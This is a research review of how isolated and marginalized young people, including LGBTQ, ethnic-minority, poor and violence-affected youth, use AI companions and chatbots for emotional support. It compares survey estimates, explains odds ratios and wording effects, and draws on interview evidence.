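# Benefits and risks of AI companions for isolated and marginalized young people

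## What AI companions are and which young people are concerned

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and CHAI are designed for this purpose and offer artificial characters to talk to as friends, partners or confidants. Some people also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini as companions, talking to them about their lives. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb and Mann (2025) write that the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had grown attached to a companion, brought the risks to national attention in the United States. Lawmakers have since moved to restrict minors' access.

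Marginalized young people, meaning those who face stigma, discrimination or poverty, may have more reason than others to turn to an AI companion, and more to lose if it fails them or disappears. They include sexual and gender minorities, ethnic minorities, disabled and neurodivergent young people, and victims of violence. A companion can supplement human support or replace it. Users can also become emotionally dependent on it, meaning that they find it hard to stop relying on it and that this reliance harms other parts of their lives.

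General-purpose chatbots belong in the definition because they are what most young people have at hand. In the survey behind Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 40% of American children aged 9 to 17 named ChatGPT as the AI they used most, and 24% named one of Google's tools. A teenager who tells ChatGPT about a breakup is doing much the same thing as one who tells Replika, but a count of companion app users would include only the second. The wider definition makes companion users harder to count, because the same teenager may also use ChatGPT for algebra. Researchers therefore cannot rely on the number of accounts. They have to ask people what they use chatbots for, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

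### How many young people use them

Estimates of AI companion use among young Americans range from 12% to 72%. The highest comes from Robb and Mann, who surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 for Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that recommends that nobody under 18 use companions. They described companions to respondents as "digital friends or characters" and gave examples of their use, such as chatting about the day, talking through feelings, inventing a character and role-playing. They also told respondents that ChatGPT or Claude could count if used as a companion. By this definition, 72% had tried a companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

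The description is broad, since chatting about "anything on your mind" includes most conversations that are not homework. In an email to Education Week (2025), Robb wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with the language models they run on, though he thought the number of real users was still large. The headline of Common Sense Media's press release, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), gives the broadest figure. In the same questionnaire, only 33% of all teenagers said they used companions for some kind of social interaction or relationship, and 12% for emotional or mental health support.

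That last figure can be compared with results from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers in the autumn of 2025 about particular uses of chatbots rather than about companions. They found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots, 16% had used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The two surveys roughly agree on emotional support, although their figures of 72% and 12% seem to contradict each other.

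Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21 in February and March 2025 and found that 13.1% had sought "advice or help" from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*). That November, most of the same researchers asked 1,009 people of the same ages a similar question and got 19.2%. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a rise of almost half.

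| Survey | Ages and date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 13–17, April–May 2025 | Ever using an AI companion | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | 13–17, April–May 2025 | Using companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17, September–October 2025 | Ever using a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21, February–March 2025 | Seeking advice or help from generative AI when sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% |
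| McBain and colleagues | 12–21, November 2025 | Asking a chatbot for mental health advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Common Sense Media | 9–17, March 2026 | Ever using AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users |

Some of the RAND increase is probably real, but the question changed between the two surveys. The November version added "stressed" to the list of feelings, and stress is much more common than sadness or anger. It also used "AI chatbots" instead of "generative AI" and named Character.AI and Meta AI among its examples. The team drew the first sample from two survey panels and the second from only one. The share of advice seekers who sought advice at least monthly fell from 65.5% to 42.8%, so these regular users made up about 8.6% of all young people in early 2025 and 8.2% in November. The increase therefore came from less frequent users,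 either because occasional use grew or because the looser question picked up more of them.

The most recent children's survey found a higher share using even broader wording. Of the children who used any AI, 37% had discussed "feelings or personal problems" with it, or about 32% of all 1,204 respondents. A child can mention a personal problem without seeking support for it. The figures also vary with age. In RAND's November survey the share was 24.1% among those aged 18 to 21, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, based on a February 2026 survey, is consistent with that. Taken together, the surveys suggest that by the end of 2025 between one in eight and one in five young Americans had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and that many more had chatted with one about their lives.

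These samples represent the general population well but marginalized young people less well. Pew reached teenagers through their parents, and its results describe only those who live with them. RAND also needed an adult panel member's consent to question a minor, and it surveyed only in English. Young people who are homeless or estranged from their families hardly appear, and teenagers who hide something at home may also leave it out of a questionnaire that came through a parent.

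### Isolation, loneliness and minority stress

Isolation is having few or no supportive contacts, while loneliness is feeling the lack of them. A pupil can be lonely in a crowded school, or have only one good friend and not feel lonely. A chatbot appeals to isolated people because it is available. Among the companion users Robb and Mann surveyed, 17% said they used companions because they were always there when they needed someone to talk to. Lonely people are probably drawn more by the sense of being heard. In 2026, a quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI told Common Sense Media that it sometimes seemed to understand them better than most people do.

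Minority stress is the added strain that members of a minority experience from stigma, rejection and hiding their identity. Researchers use it to explain why minorities have worse mental health on average. In its *2025 U.S. National Survey* (2026), the Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention charity for LGBTQ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer) young people, attributes their higher suicide risk to mistreatment and stigma rather than to their identity itself. The same reasoning applies to racism, which 32% of the LGBTQ respondents of color had experienced in the past year.

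Hiding one's sexual orientation or gender identity is the part of minority stress most relevant to chatbots. Of respondents aged 13 to 17 who had a regular doctor or other primary care provider, 56% had not told that provider their sexual orientation or gender identity. A quarter of transgender and nonbinary respondents lived with nobody who respected their pronouns. A young person in that position takes some risk of being outed, meaning that their orientation or identity is disclosed without their consent, whenever they confide in another person. Confiding in a chatbot seems less risky, but a parent can pick up an unlocked phone, and Robb and Mann point out that Character.AI's terms in June 2025 gave the company a perpetual and irrevocable license over what users typed.

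### The shortage of human help

Many of these young people have few alternatives to a chatbot. In the Trevor Project's survey, 84% of respondents had wanted mental health care in the past year, and 44% of those, or about 37% of all respondents, could not get it. This is a strict measure of unmet need because it excludes people who got some care but less than they wanted, such as someone who had two sessions and needed ten.

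The reasons respondents gave help explain why a chatbot might appeal. The most common was cost (46%), followed by fear of talking to someone about their mental health (39%), fear of not being taken seriously (37%) and reluctance to ask a parent for permission (33%). Another concern, reported by 29%, was that someone would call the police or have them hospitalized against their will, and 28% did not think a provider would understand their orientation or identity. A free chatbot removes the cost and does not require a parent's signature. These responses do not show whether its answers are any good.

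The survey had more than 16,000 respondents aged 13 to 24, but they were not a random sample. The charity recruited them through social media advertising, influencers, LGBTQ organizations and its own channels, which probably brought in people who were already looking for support. The 44% figure therefore can't be taken as an estimate for all LGBTQ young people. Many other adolescents also go without care. McBain and colleagues cite federal data in which 40% of all American adolescents with a recent major depressive episode had received no mental health care.

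Crisis lines are meant to reach people whom ordinary care misses. The United States opened 988, a national suicide and crisis line, in July 2022, and later that year added a route for LGBTQ people under 25. Callers pressed 3 to reach a specially trained counselor, and could also text or chat. The Trevor Project's *988 Lifeline and Crisis Services Use Among LGBTQ+ Young People* reports nearly 1.6 million contacts over about three years. Among survey respondents who knew of the route, those aged 13 to 17, people of color, those short of money and those in rural areas were the most likely to have used it. About two-thirds of its users found it at least moderately helpful, though transgender and nonbinary users rated it lower. The Trevor Project helped run the service, so it has an interest in these findings.

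The federal government closed 988's dedicated service for LGBTQ young people on July 17, 2025. SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees 988, said that the line would "no longer silo" these callers, that its general counselors would serve them competently, and that the money allocated for the service had run out. Use of the service was rising at the time, according to *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF. The main line stayed open, so callers could still reach a crisis counselor. But in earlier research cited by the Trevor Project, 26% of young people who had used an LGBTQ-specific crisis service said that without it they would not have contacted any other helpline.

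The gap lasted more than 14 months. The option came back at the end of September 2026, after pressure from Congress and without the Trevor Project as a provider, according to The Advocate's *Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line* (2026). When the magazine asked what transgender callers could expect, the health department cited "gender ideology extremism" in its reply. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention confirmed that the option was operating again (Gebbia, 2026, *AFSP Statement by Bob Gebbia, CEO, on Restoration of Specialized 988 Support*).

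### Odds ratios and the question of cause

Studies of who uses chatbots often report adjusted odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who do not. In RAND's November survey, 25% of females had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, which gives odds of 25 to 75, or 0.33. The published totals imply about 14% for males, which gives odds of 14 to 86, or 0.16. Dividing 0.33 by 0.16 gives an odds ratio of about 2.

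McBain and colleagues report an adjusted figure of 2.10 for females compared with males, holding constant age, race and ethnicity, region, whether they lived in a metropolitan area, and whether they had recently talked to a physician about mental health. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.36 to 3.23. This range excludes 1, the value that would mean no difference between females and males.

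Doubling the odds of a behavior less than doubles its likelihood. In the example, 25% is about 1.8 times 14%, and the discrepancy grows as the behavior becomes more common. McBain and colleagues confuse odds with likelihood when they compare how often Black and White users asked for such advice. They describe the Black users as "over 5 times more likely" to ask at least monthly. Their figure, 5.45, is an odds ratio. If 40% of the White users asked at least monthly, five times that share would be an impossible 200%. An odds ratio of 5.45 would put the Black share at about 78%, or roughly double. The estimate also rests on only 16 Black users, and its interval runs from 1.44 to 20.66.

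The RAND model does not adjust for income, sexual orientation, disability or loneliness, so any of these could explain a difference that seems to be due to age or sex.

Statistical adjustment also cannot establish cause from a survey taken at one moment. In Common Sense Media's 2026 data, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than monthly or never. The organization offers two explanations: lonely children may go to AI for support, or heavy use may crowd out healthier ways of coping. A third is that something else, such as bullying, causes both. All three would produce the same percentages. The problem is clearer in RAND's data, where young people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had higher odds of also asking a chatbot (odds ratio 1.89). Distress leading young people to both is a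 more plausible explanation than physicians leading them to chatbots.

The 988 closure could be misread in the same way. It fell between RAND's two surveys, and the share of young people asking chatbots for advice rose from the first to the second. But neither analysis broke down its results by sexual orientation or gender identity, and neither followed callers. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly to see which came first, or randomly assign chatbot use and compare the groups. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey every year with new children, which will show changes in the population but not in individual children.

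## Which young people turn to chatbots for support

RAND's and Common Sense Media's totals describe young people in general. To compare marginalized young people with others, researchers need a sample large enough to include several hundred of them and a questionnaire that covers identity, money and loneliness as well as chatbot use. The largest survey of this kind, reported in *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026), found that 2.7% of 24,132 pupils in England had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. Pupils were more likely to have done so if they were trans or gender-diverse, from an ethnic minority, often lonely, or often short of food.

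Other surveys report totals about ten times as high. American evidence also indicates that LGBTQ young people are more likely than their peers to reject AI altogether.

### The OxWell survey of English pupils

The English figures come from the 2025 OxWell Student Survey, which pupils in secondary schools and further education colleges filled in during the school day between February and May. Local authorities invited every school in their area, and most of those that took part were in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. The sample is large but not random, because schools decided whether to join. Most pupils were aged 11 to 18, with an average age of 14. Parents of pupils under 16 could opt them out but did not have to sign anything, and the survey collected no identifying details. Teenagers who were hiding something from their parents therefore had less to fear from this survey than from one sent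 through a parent.

The sample probably lacks some of the pupils in most difficulty, because those who were not in school could not take part. The researchers also excluded two non-mainstream schools. Of the 32,102 remaining pupils who agreed to take part, a quarter did not reach the question about AI.

That question listed places where pupils might have found mental health support in the past year, from information websites to specialist services. In total, 662 pupils ticked "AI/LLM platforms (e.g. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot)", where LLM stands for large language model. All three examples are general-purpose chatbots, so a pupil who confided in a Character.AI character may not have ticked the box.

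The researchers then compared users with non-users on each of ten traits, holding the other nine constant. The last column of the table below converts some of their odds ratios into percentages.

| Group | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) | Illustrative share of users |
|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | 3.27 (2.64–4.04) | 8.3% |
| Trans or gender-diverse | 2.24 (1.61–3.09) | 5.9% |
| Often short of food | 1.87 (1.18–2.85) | 4.9% |
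| Often lonely | 1.58 (1.20–2.10) | 4.2% |
| Ever self-harmed | 1.39 (1.09–1.78) | 3.7% |

For trans and gender-diverse pupils, an odds ratio of 2.24 implies a share of about 5.9% if the 2.7% average for all pupils is used as the baseline. A share of 2.7% means odds of 2.7 to 97.3, or 0.0277. Multiplying by 2.24 gives odds of 0.0622, and dividing 0.0622 by 1.0622 gives 5.9%. This is an illustration and not a result of the study, because the 2.7% average includes trans pupils, whereas the odds ratio compares them with a reference group whose share may be different. Because so few pupils reported this use, an odds ratio of 2.24 means roughly twice the likelihood, but more than nine in ten trans pupils would still not have reported it. About 650 pupils in the sample were trans or gender-diverse, so the estimate probably rests on a few dozen users.

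The ratio of 2.24 is adjusted for anxiety, loneliness and bullying. If minority stress makes trans pupils more anxious, lonelier and more often bullied, and this distress leads them to seek help, the adjustment removes much of that effect, and the unadjusted gap may well be wider. Fear that a person would out them could explain some of the remaining gap. So could heavier use of AI in general, which was not among the ten traits. Sexual orientation was not among them either, so the study has no separate results for gay, lesbian or bisexual pupils.

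Pupils from every ethnic minority group had higher odds of using chatbots for support than White pupils, with an odds ratio of 3.27 for pupils in the "other" category. The odds were also 1.46 times as high for each standard deviation increase in symptoms of depression and anxiety. Compared with pupils who were not bullied, the odds were higher for those bullied occasionally (1.42) and those bullied two or three times a month (1.57), but there was no clear difference for pupils bullied more often. Either the most bullied pupils are no more likely to use chatbots, or there were too few of them to tell.

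### What the English users thought of it

Of the 580 users who rated the support, 55.9% called it helpful, 31.4% neither helpful nor unhelpful, and 12.8% unhelpful. By comparison, HealthDay reported that 92.7% of users in RAND's first American survey found the advice somewhat or very helpful. Much of the difference may come from the answer options. English pupils who found ChatGPT slightly useful had to choose between "helpful" and "neither", while Americans could choose "somewhat helpful".

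Okechukwu and colleagues found that Asian pupils were the only group significantly more likely than others to call the support helpful (odds ratio 2.14). In RAND's first survey, Black respondents were much less likely than White respondents to call it helpful (odds ratio 0.15). These results concern different groups in different countries, but they are a reason not to assume that all ethnic minorities experience chatbots the same way. Okechukwu and colleagues found no difference in helpfulness for trans pupils and most other groups, but their analysis included only 541 users and could easily have missed one.

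Of the 649 chatbot users who answered, 63.2% would have liked more mental health support from at least one of the sources listed. This is a looser measure of unmet need than the Trevor Project's, because it includes pupils who had plenty of help and wanted a little more. The odds of wanting more were about twice as high among users who often felt lonely (2.06) or had ever self-harmed (2.12). They were higher still among those who were often short of food (3.25), but the interval for that estimate, 1.06 to 12.28, is too wide to tell how much higher. The 63.2% covers only pupils who had used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatbots leave more need unmet than school counselors or friends do.

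Nearly all the users (92.1%) had also had some other kind of support during the year, and 46.1% had received it from health services or social care. The researchers conclude that chatbots supplement other support rather than replace it. The data fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because a pupil who turned to ChatGPT only after counseling had ended would still count as having used both. So would a chatbot user who had talked to a friend once. Of the users, 16.5% had found all their support online, and 52 pupils (7.9%) had used only AI. The researchers point out that schools and clinics are unlikely to notice these pupils.

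### Victims of violence, students and LGBTQ young people

The Youth Endowment Fund, which works to prevent youth violence in England and Wales, surveyed nearly 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its report *AI and Teenagers* found that 25% had used an AI chatbot for mental health support in the past year. The share was 38% among victims of serious violence and 44% among teenagers who had committed it, compared with 23% among those with no such experience.

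Those figures put the odds of being a user about twice as high for victims and about 2.6 times as high for perpetrators. These ratios are similar in size to several in OxWell, but they are unadjusted. An obvious possible confounder is diagnosed mental health or neurodevelopmental conditions, which 73% of victims had, against 19% of teenagers who had not experienced violence. The fund's comparison does not separate the effect of violence from that of having such a condition. Most teenagers who turned to a chatbot had not been involved in violence, since the overall figure is only two percentage points above the figure for those untouched by it.

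The pattern is similar for sexual harm online. Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,003 children aged 9 to 17 in late 2025. Its *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) reports that after an online sexual interaction, 15% turned to AI, compared with 7% after being bullied or made to feel uncomfortable online. Surgo Health, an AI research company, surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 and also found that those exposed to violence at home were among the heaviest users, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*.

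A larger share of university students than of OxWell's pupils used chatbots this way. In the University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026), a quarter of 2,020 students had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months. They had asked it for advice when distressed, used it to understand their mental health, or treated it as a personal therapist or coach. More than a third of those with very low wellbeing had done so. Only 9.1% of invited students took part, and all were at one university. If students who used AI for support were more likely to respond, a quarter is an overestimate.

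The highest figure for LGBTQ young people comes from the United States. The Trevor Project's *Latest Research* summarizes a brief of November 18, 2026, in which 40% of participants in the charity's Project SPARK study had used an AI chatbot for mental health support at some point. The charity set up SPARK to survey 1,689 LGBTQ people aged 13 to 24 every six months. Of these, 68% were people of color, and 53% were transgender, nonbinary or questioning their gender. In the charity's separate national survey, 76% had used AI tools of any kind.

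The gap between SPARK's 40% and RAND's 19.2% is not good evidence that LGBTQ young people are twice as likely to use chatbots for support. RAND's respondents were aged 12 to 21, and use rises with age. SPARK's participants had agreed to answer repeated questionnaires about their mental health, and 38% had considered suicide at the start of the study. Everyone in SPARK is LGBTQ, so the study has no comparison group. It does show that this use is common in a large and diverse group of LGBTQ young people, which most earlier research could not. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* (Shekarchi, Eleuteri and colleagues, 2026) found only 12 studies with direct evidence from LGBTQ young people. Most were small tests or design projects, and none measured how common chatbot use is.

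### Why the totals differ so much

| Survey | Respondents | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 pupils in England | AI as one of many sources of mental health support, past year | 2.7% |
| Youth Endowment Fund | Nearly 11,000 aged 13–17, England and Wales | Chatbots for mental health support, past year | 25% |
| University of Bath | 2,020 students at one English university | Generative AI for mental health support, past six months | About 25% |
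| The Trevor Project | LGBTQ people aged 13–24 in the United States | Chatbots for mental health support, ever | 40% |

The gap between the first two rows is the puzzling one. Differences between countries probably don't explain it, because nearly all the teenagers in both surveys live in England. Teenagers' habits do vary internationally. In Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), 46% of Brazilian teenagers used chatbots daily, though many had begun only recently.

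The date of a survey also matters, because use has grown quickly. *Chatbot-delivered mental health support* (Rackoff, Zhang and Newman, 2025) found that only 5% of 428 American university students surveyed in early 2024 had sought mental health support from a chatbot. Okechukwu and colleagues expect that use has risen since their own survey. But growth of about a half, which RAND measured between its two surveys, would raise 2.7% to only 4%. RAND also found 13.1% in February and March 2025, when English pupils were already filling in the OxWell questionnaire.

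Age explains a little more. In the OxWell sample, 55.7% of pupils were in the first stage of secondary school, roughly ages 11 to 14, and McBain and colleagues found that the odds of use among Americans aged 15 to 17 were 2.84 times those among 12- to 14-year-olds. But even if all 662 users in the OxWell sample were among the older 44.3% of pupils, they would make up only 6.2% of that group.

The remaining possible explanations are the wording and the sample. Okechukwu and colleagues favor the wording. Many other studies ask people how they use AI and include mental health among the uses, whereas OxWell asked about mental health support and listed AI alongside clinics and counselors. A girl who tells ChatGPT about a falling-out with her best friend may not think of that as mental health support, especially when the same list includes specialist services. The Youth Endowment Fund reported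 chatbots among forms of online support, a category that seems to fit such a conversation better. The two samples may also differ in unmeasured ways, and a classroom offers limited privacy for answering questions about mental health.

Question wording is the most plausible main cause, but no one has tested this by putting both questions to the same pupils. Until someone does, the OxWell figure is best read as the share of pupils who regard a chatbot as part of their mental health support, a smaller group than those who have told a chatbot their troubles. Comparing groups within a survey is safer than comparing totals across surveys, because everyone in a survey answered the same question.

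### LGBTQ young people who avoid AI

In March 2026, the Rithm Project, an American organization that studies young people's relationships, published a survey of 2,383 people aged 13 to 24, according to the news site The 74. In *It's there when people aren't*, Hannah Groos, a youth fellow who worked on the survey, reports that 34% of LGBTQ respondents were "conscious abstainers", who avoid AI because of their values, compared with 13.5% of other respondents. LGBTQ respondents also had the lowest rates of nearly every risky behavior in the survey, including dependence on AI and using it in place of people, even though they had more anxiety and felt more strongly that they had no one to turn to. The exception was that they were more likely to hide their AI use from others.

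LGBTQ respondents were not among the heaviest users despite their distress and lack of support, which suggests that these alone do not send young people to chatbots. Will Liem, a researcher who works with a council of 20 to 30 LGBTQ teenagers, offered Groos an explanation. He had planned to design an AI tool with the group, but many of them turned against the idea during 2025 because of AI's environmental impact, its treatment of workers and the sources of its training data. He thinks young people whom institutions have treated badly learn early to ask who benefits from a system and who gets hurt.

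Not all of the abstainers have given up AI completely. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* explains that the Rithm researchers sorted respondents into four clusters by how they used AI. The conscious abstainers make up 55% of a cluster that uses AI "infrequently or never", and one 18-year-old among them said only that they had cut down. The published percentages imply that the LGBTQ group was small, perhaps 200 people.

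A second piece of contrary evidence comes from Cindy Liu, a psychologist at the hospital group Mass General Brigham, and her colleagues, who analyzed answers from 675 American college students in the 2024–2025 academic year. Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Students with Highest Distress Use AI for Mental Health* reports that 18% had used AI for mental health. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Young People Turn to AI for Mental Health Support*, lesbian, gay, bisexual and queer students, and students of nonbinary or other gender, made up a larger share of those who never used AI. Symptoms predicted use for mental health, with odds ratios of about 2 for moderate depression, severe anxiety and suicidality and 2.49 for severe depression, but the abstract does not list sexual orientation among the predictors.

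Frequent use of AI for any purpose, such as help with essays, was by far the strongest predictor of students turning to it for support, with an odds ratio above 11. Students who avoid AI on principle are therefore unlikely to confide in it, however distressed they are.

The study is limited as evidence about LGBTQ students. Only about 120 of the 675 students had used AI for mental health, so a moderate difference by orientation could have gone undetected. One of the two institutions was an art and design school, according to Fordham Now, a news service of Fordham University, where one of the researchers teaches. Art students may have their own reasons to dislike image and text generators. If that school also had a larger share of queer students than the public university that made up the rest of the sample, some of the apparent link between orientation and avoiding AI would be due to the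 choice of schools.

A third American survey, Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), shows no sign that LGBTQ young people avoid chatbots. Among children and teenagers, 66% of LGBTQ respondents had used an AI chatbot or companion, compared with 68% of others. Only 80 respondents were LGBTQ, so the first figure could easily be ten points off in either direction. Like Pew, Thorn reached its respondents through their parents or caregivers. Both figures also include anyone who tried ChatGPT once and then gave it up on principle.

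### All young people, or only those who use AI

Findings about LGBTQ young people may conflict largely because studies calculate rates among different groups, such as all respondents or only those who use AI. In the Rithm sample, 66% of LGBTQ respondents and 86.5% of others were not conscious abstainers from AI. Suppose that 20% of the non-abstainers in each group relied on AI emotionally. Then 13% of all LGBTQ respondents and 17% of all others would rely on it. LGBTQ young people would appear less at risk, even though non-abstainers in both groups were equally likely to rely on AI. For the overall rates to match at 17%, about 26% of LGBTQ non-abstainers would have to rely on it.

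Groos does not break down the risky behaviors in this way, so the size of this effect is unknown. Still, the arithmetic shows that the surveys need not contradict each other. LGBTQ young people may include both an unusually large group who refuse to use AI and a large group who use it for support. An average would hide both groups, and a policy based on it would suit neither. The finding on secrecy complicates this further, because people who hide their AI use from family and friends may also leave it out of a questionnaire.

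That objection doesn't quite apply to the OxWell result, which covers all pupils, whether or not they used AI. Trans and gender-diverse pupils still had higher odds of using it for support. If more of them also refused AI, the difference among the remaining pupils would be larger. But the pupils were younger than most of the Americans, and they answered in early 2025, before or during the months when Liem saw opinion change among his teenagers. The OxWell finding also concerns gender identity, while the finding on the 675 students concerns mainly sexual orientation. Trans young people may well use chatbots for support more than their peers, while gay and bisexual young people do not.

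The evidence on loneliness and poverty is also mixed. Lonely and food-insecure pupils in England had higher odds of turning to AI, yet the Rithm cluster that used AI least was the poorest and most socially isolated of the four. Poverty and isolation were especially pronounced among "AI non-participants", the roughly one in eight respondents who do not know how to use AI or cannot see how it would help them. According to Spark & Stitch Institute, the Rithm researchers warn that low-income young people have both less access to AI and weaker social ties. Isolated young people seem to be common both among those who confide in chatbots and among those who hardly use them, so a campaign that looks for isolated teenagers on Character.AI would miss the second group.

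The finding for Asian young people is better supported. In Liu's study, Asian students had about twice the odds of using AI for mental health, in a different country and age group from the OxWell pupils. Liu and her colleagues suggest that formal care may feel out of reach to these students. They also found that the share of Asian students was lowest among those who never used AI, higher among those who used it for other things, and highest among those who used it for mental health. Familiarity with AI could therefore explain part of the English result, since the OxWell model did not account for it. The two populations also differ, because "Asian" in English official statistics includes Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people. There is much less data on Black young people. In Thorn's survey, 70% of Black and 74% of Latino respondents had used a chatbot or companion, compared with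 64% of White respondents, but these figures cover use of any kind, not use for support specifically.

### Disabled, neurodivergent and care-experienced young people

Evidence on disability is scarce. In the University of Bath survey, students who had declared a disability turned to AI for support more often than other students. British students can declare a mental health condition as a disability, so this result may partly repeat the finding about low wellbeing. The survey does not show whether deaf students or wheelchair users are more likely than others to confide in a chatbot.

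OxWell asked pupils whether they considered themselves neurodivergent, a term that covers conditions such as autism and ADHD. Okechukwu and colleagues do not report a significant link between neurodivergence and chatbot use. Their model held distress, loneliness and bullying constant, so neurodivergent pupils could still be overrepresented among users if they experience more of all three. The Youth Endowment Fund's figures can't show whether they are, because they combine neurodevelopmental conditions with mental health diagnoses. But 53% of teenagers with a diagnosis of either kind were getting no professional help, which may be a reason to study the question.

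None of the surveys reports chatbot use among young people who have lived in foster or residential care, and care experience was not one of OxWell's ten traits. Children in care can also be hard to reach through surveys that need a parent's permission. If a future round of OxWell includes a question about care experience, it is the most likely of these surveys to reach enough of these children for a comparison, because it is large and uses an opt-out design.

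## What young people say the chatbots give them

In interviews, young people give fairly consistent accounts of why they confide in chatbots. They are troubled by something, and the people around them are absent, hostile or unable to give the help they want. They tell a chatbot instead because doing so carries little social risk, and it replies gently. Some then discuss what they have worked out with a friend or partner, while others do not.

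For many young people, a chatbot is a second choice. Will Liem, the researcher whose council of LGBTQ teenagers partly turned against AI, told Groos that all of his participants wished for a person they could trust, and none wished for an app or a tool. When he suggested that teenagers go to AI because friends, parents and therapists seem unavailable, one council member agreed that the real issue was a lack of healthcare, not a love of AI.

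### The interviews and their limits

Liem's council meets on a private server on Discord, a chat platform. He studies how its members explore their sexual orientation and gender identity with and without AI, and they help him interpret his findings. The cases below are short retellings from Groos's edited interview with him and do not include the conversations themselves.

Two other American projects recruited more broadly. For its report *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), the youth mental health organization Hopelab worked with Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving to hold four focus groups with 19 high school students and interview 11 other young people individually. All 11 interviewees already used AI for support, and the report focuses on why people choose AI over humans, so it contains more reasons for replacing human support with AI than for using both. *Young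 People's AI Use for Social and Emotional Purposes* (Figueroa, Lara Lombarde and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews and focus groups with 48 people. Hopelab took part in both projects and both cover ages 14 to 22, so they may share participants, and the combined total may be fewer than 78 people.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from adults. Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Experience of LGBTQ+ People Using Large Language Model Based Chatbots*, interviewed 31 adults recruited through Reddit forums about chatbots. Their study is now mostly of historical interest because chatbots have changed since then. One participant complained that a chatbot might forget by the next day what she had told it, whereas Hopelab lists memory of earlier conversations among the things that make today's replies relatable. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*,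 collected written answers from 73 adults, mostly LGBTQ.

| Source | Participants | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Liem, interviewed by Groos | 20–30 LGBTQ teenagers | Advisory council and interviews |
| Hopelab | 30 people aged 14–22, with extra LGBTQ young people and young people of color | Focus groups and interviews |
| Figueroa and colleagues | 48 people aged 14–22 | Focus groups and interviews |
| Ma and colleagues | 31 adults using chatbots at least weekly, 18 of them LGBTQ | Interviews |
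| Hobbs and colleagues | 73 adults, 60 of them LGBTQ; 17 of the 73 aged 18–24 | Online survey with written answers |

Interviews like these can show that some young people have a particular reason for using chatbots and how one step leads to another, but not how common that reason is, because none of the samples is random and people who like talking to chatbots may be more willing to discuss it. They also can't show that the chatbot made the difference, since nobody knows what the same teenager would have done without one. Liem's council members talk to one another, so their views are less independent than those of 20 or 30 strangers, though their help probably keeps him from misreading them.

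An interviewer's wording can also put people off. According to Spark & Stitch Institute, the Rithm researchers learned early that many young people rejected the term "AI companion" because it carried a stigma. The term "AI character" worked much better.

Teenagers describe similar motives in Reddit posts that no researcher prompted, so the motives in the interviews are not just a product of the questions. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (Zhu, 2026) used language models to sort 11,083 posts about AI from the Reddit forum r/teenagers into themes. Some posters had turned to Character.AI because they had no one else to talk to, or told a chatbot things they kept from family and friends. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found descriptions of comfort, identity exploration and practice for relationships among 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers.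 But Reddit posters are anonymous, so these studies cannot show whether marginalized teenagers have different motives from others. On r/teenagers, the odds that a post about AI was mainly about companionship fell by about 13% a year between January 2023 and July 2026, while AI posts as a whole became more common.

### When other people are absent, hostile or unsuited

Some young people turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to ask. A white nonbinary young adult who was estranged from their family told Hopelab that they used chatbots for the advice an adult would normally give. A young Latino man went to ChatGPT one night when he felt empty and had no one to talk to. Others could not afford the help they wanted. One of the adults surveyed by Hobbs and colleagues used AI because it was free, but would always have preferred a therapist.

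Others have friends but do not want to burden them. A multiracial nonbinary young adult had been telling a friend about trouble with a partner until the friend went through a breakup and could not bear to hear about conflict. The young adult then turned to a chatbot "out of respect". Hopelab cites research suggesting that talking through problems, even sad ones, strengthens friendships. If so, teenagers who use chatbots to spare their friends may also be missing a chance to strengthen those friendships.

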